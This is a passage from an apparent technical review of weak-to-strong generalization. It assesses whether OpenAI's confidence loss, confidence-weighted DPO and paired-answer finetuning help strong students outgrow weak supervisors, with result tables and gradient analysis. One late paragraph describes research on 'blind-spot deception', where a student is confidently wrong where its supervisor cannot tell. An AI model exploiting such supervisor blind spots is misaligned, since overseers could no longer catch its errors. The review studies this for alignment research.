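Here $L_{\text{EDL}}$ is the evidential loss, $\hat f$ is the student's top class, and $\alpha$ rises linearly from 0. With a single supervisor, Cui and colleagues use ordinary cross-entropy, which gives OpenAI's loss without the batch threshold, so their experiments also test the original loss directly.

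### Clear gains in classification, none in generation

The classification task was SciQ, with Qwen-7B as the student. The generation task was slot filling, in which Llama-2-7B picked out details such as times and names from commands to a home assistant and wrote them in a structured format. The slot-filling score gives partial credit for near matches. The table shows results with and without the confidence term, averaged over three runs.

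| Supervisor | SciQ: without | SciQ: with | Slot filling: without | Slot filling: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 80.8 | 82.8 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| OPT-1.3B | 80.7 | 84.1 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 77.5 | 79.3 | 70.2 | 69.1 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| All five, simple combination | 83.2 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 69.4 |
| All five, Bayesian | 83.1 | 86.6 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
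| Strong ceiling | 89.8 | – | 74.8 | – |

On SciQ, the confidence loss helped with all five single supervisors, by an average of 2.0 accuracy points (11 PGR points). The naive students were already 9 to 11 points ahead of their supervisors, so this fits the pattern in other groups' results. The pattern also appeared on CosmosQA, where the loss added 1.7 points with OPT and 4.6 with Pythia but subtracted 0.1 with GPT-2 Large, whose naive student was only 1 point ahead.

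In classification, the Bayesian method depended on the confidence term. Without the term, it did no better on SciQ than simple averaging of the five supervisors' losses. When the term was included, it led by 1.3 points and reached a PGR of 83%.

In slot filling, the confidence loss lowered the score with four of the five single supervisors, but the average change was only −0.1 points. None of the five differences is larger than about 1.5 standard errors. The one gain, with OPT, is especially unreliable because the three baseline runs had a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

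In text generation, the clearest effect of the confidence term was to lower the score by 2.2 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, with all five supervisors in a simple combination. With the Bayesian loss, it raised the score by 0.3 points, about a quarter of a standard error. Cui and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian approach makes better use of the student's predictions, but the figures support a weaker claim, that it may prevent the confidence term from lowering the score.

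The soft token labels mattered far more. The five-supervisor Bayesian student scored 65.6 when it trained on definite tokens instead. Adding the supervisors' probabilities raised the score to 70.4, and filling in the alternatives from the student's output raised it to 72.1.

Part of the final score may also depend on true labels. In slot filling, Cui and colleagues gave the supervisors different weights based on performance, which added about 8 PGR points compared with equal weights. The order of the weights matches how well students did with each supervisor, which no one could measure without true labels.

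These results don't prove that generation itself is the obstacle. The naive slot-filling students ranged from 1 point behind their supervisors to 4 points ahead, and even in classification, the loss has rarely helped much when the student's lead was this small. The outputs were also short and mostly copied from the command, so the task is a poor test of errors that build up over long answers. The Bayesian method also did poorly as a classification baseline in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. That paper leaves the confidence loss out of its preference tests.

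### A preference step with the supervisors as judges

Cui and colleagues then trained their best student further with a form of direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). It compares the model's probabilities $\pi$ with those of a frozen starting copy, $\pi_0$:

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right], \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

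The function $\sigma$ turns the margin $m$ into a number between 0 and 1, which acts as the student's probability that $y^+$ is the better answer. The constant $\beta$ controls how sensitive the loss is to changes from the starting copy.

The student wrote several answers to each command, and the supervisors scored each answer by the probability they assigned to it. The answers with the highest and lowest weighted scores formed a pair. To allow for mistakes, Cui and colleagues used a conservative version of DPO that assumes 10% of the preferences are reversed, which sets the target for $\sigma(m)$ to 0.9 instead of 1.

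The average score rose from 72.1 to 72.4, and PGR from 67% to 71%. All three runs improved, by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if the step made no difference. The student proposes the answers in this step and the supervisors choose between them, so the step doesn't test whether relying on the student's own judgment helps.

### Pairing each weak answer with a strong one

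Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, wanted to compare their method with the confidence loss, but they couldn't change the loss when finetuning their student, the closed model GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's service. As a substitute, they gave each training question two answers, one from the supervisor and one from the student itself.

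The student had to learn to talk like a pirate from answers written by small open models that were instructed to answer as pirates. These answers had the right style but often the wrong facts. Falcon-7B, for example, wrote that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in a film that starred Paul Newman. Ideally, the student would learn the style without the errors.

GPT-4o graded the students' replies to 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, scoring content and style from 1 to 10. Each table cell gives the content score, then the style score. The table also includes bootstrapping, in which the supervisor trains GPT-3.5 Turbo and that model trains GPT-4o-mini. The third method, refinement, shows the strong model several of the supervisor's answers as examples, has it write new answers to the training questions, and finetunes it on them.

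| Supervisor | Paired answers: TruthfulQA | Paired answers: AlpacaEval | Bootstrapping: TruthfulQA | Bootstrapping: AlpacaEval | Refinement: TruthfulQA | Refinement: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.92 / 2.38 | 8.58 / 2.42 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 6.14 / 8.65 | 7.33 / 7.99 | 8.08 / 6.71 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.45 / 5.65 | 8.33 / 3.14 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 7.03 / 8.31 | 7.07 / 7.70 | 8.12 / 6.26 |
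| Mistral 7B | 7.18 / 3.57 | 8.26 / 2.74 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 4.59 / 7.30 | 7.07 / 7.85 | 8.26 / 5.74 |
| Falcon 7B | 6.14 / 3.57 | 7.41 / 2.84 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 3.19 / 3.66 | 7.58 / 5.70 | 8.20 / 4.10 |

With paired answers, the student kept most of its accuracy but learned little of the style. Its content scores averaged 7.5 and its style scores 3.3, compared with 4.5 and 7.1 for bootstrapping, and 7.7 and 6.5 for refinement. Somerstep and colleagues report that naive finetuning also reduced content scores substantially, but they show those scores only in graphs.

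The substitute gives the two answers equal weight, which is like setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 in the confidence loss. But the confidence loss has a warm-up and recomputes the student's answer throughout training, while the substitute uses fixed answers that the strong model gave before finetuning. These answers are in ordinary English, so half of the training data teaches the student not to sound like a pirate, and the low style scores follow almost directly.

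Mixing two texts also works differently from mixing two yes-or-no labels. Mixed labels become a single probability, and the student still gives one definite answer, whereas a student trained on two complete replies can learn to produce either. A mid-range average style score could therefore come from a mix of full pirate replies and plain ones.

Somerstep and colleagues themselves interpret the substitute as a stronger pull towards the untrained model. In their simplified linear theory, the trained student ends up on average at

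$$\frac{1}{1+\eta}\,(\text{supervisor}) + \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,(\text{untrained student})$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a stronger pull. This is closer to the general-purpose restraints that gave OpenAI no clear improvement than to the confidence loss, which can push a student beyond its starting point. The poor style scores are therefore weak evidence against the original loss. Somerstep and colleagues also describe that loss as reducing the supervisor's influence when the supervisor is unsure, although it actually adds the student's own prediction whatever the supervisor's confidence.

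### Weighting preference pairs by the supervisor's confidence

Afzali and colleagues weight each pair by the supervisor's confidence. Their method multiplies the pair's DPO loss by $2(p-0.5)$, where $p$ is the supervisor's probability for its preferred reply. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's replies that their reward model scored above the starting model's. HH-RLHF combines the harmlessness and helpfulness data.

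| Student | Data | Human labels | All weak labels, unweighted | Most confident 30% | All weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 66.2 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpful | 66.4 | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | HH-RLHF | 64.4 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 65.1 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 54.4 | 52.3 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
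| Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF | 61.8 | 63.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |

Weighting beat unweighted training in all six comparisons, by an average of 8.5 points. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the unweighted results may come from a less favorable set of runs. In the paper's main comparison, training on human labels from HH-RLHF scores 71.5 for OPT and 71.1 for Qwen, 7 to 9 points higher than in these comparisons, for what appear to be the same models and data. A milder weight, $p$ itself, also averaged 69.4 with Qwen, compared with 60.8 for no weighting, which is a large gain for a weight that varies only between 0.5 and 1.

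Afzali and colleagues also report an average gain of 5.2 points over an earlier method for training on weak preferences. The two methods differ in their labels as well as their weighting, since the earlier method's supervisors agreed with human choices 52% to 57% of the time and the new supervisors agreed 63% to 69% of the time.

The measure may not reflect label quality very well. On HH-RLHF, the earlier method's Qwen supervisor was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet a 14-billion-parameter student trained on its labels scored 81.4, higher than the 78.8 for a student trained on human labels. One possible reason is that poor labels also produce a weaker starting model, which is easier to beat.

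The difference from the confidence loss is clearest in the gradients. The next table treats a preference pair as a yes-or-no question, where "yes" means the supervisor's preferred reply is better. The student leans towards "no" in every row, and a negative gradient pushes it towards "yes".

| Student's probability of "yes" | Supervisor's probability of "yes" | Unweighted definite label | Weighted by supervisor's confidence | Confidence loss (α = 0.5, t = 0.5) |
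|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.80 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.64 | −0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.55 | −0.44 | 0.00 |

Confidence weighting changes how strongly the student is pushed toward its supervisor's choice, but never pushes it away from that choice. Only the confidence loss can do that, as in the third row. The success of confidence weighting is therefore not evidence that a student should be trained toward its own predictions.

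The supervisor's confidence is not always useful for written answers either. For one method in their mathematics experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues asked the supervisor to rate its confidence in each solution and kept the highest-rated solutions. In all four pairings, students trained on these solutions scored 0.1 to 0.9 points lower than students trained on randomly chosen ones.

### What a test of the original idea would need

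Of these experiments, only those by Cui and colleagues test OpenAI's mechanism, by comparing results with and without the confidence term. They test it directly in classification and in an adapted form in generation. The paired answers of Somerstep and colleagues only loosely imitate the mechanism. Confidence-weighted preference training is similar to the original loss only in name.

The loss could be applied to DPO, since $\sigma(m)$ is already a two-class probability that a threshold could harden. But the student starts out identical to its frozen copy, so $\sigma(m)$ is initially exactly 0.5 for every pair, and the first hardened predictions would be meaningless. A warm-up would let the student form preferences first, but it would learn them from the supervisor's labels.

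Another way to measure the student's initial preference is to compare the probabilities it assigns to each reply. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use such a score, based on the average log probability per token, to study students after training. They look for "blind-spot deception", which they define as the student being confidently wrong where the supervisor is close to undecided. This definition does not require intent to deceive. Of the statistics they compared, the variance of the student's scores was most strongly associated with these errors.

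On such pairs, the confidence loss would reinforce the student's mistake, while confidence weighting would have little effect on it. Reply probabilities may also be a poor guide to quality. Afzali and colleagues trained small models with DPO and used the models' reply probabilities to predict human choices, but the predictions were right only 51% to 56% of the time. A larger student might do better, but researchers would need to check its preferences against human choices before using a loss that reinforces them.
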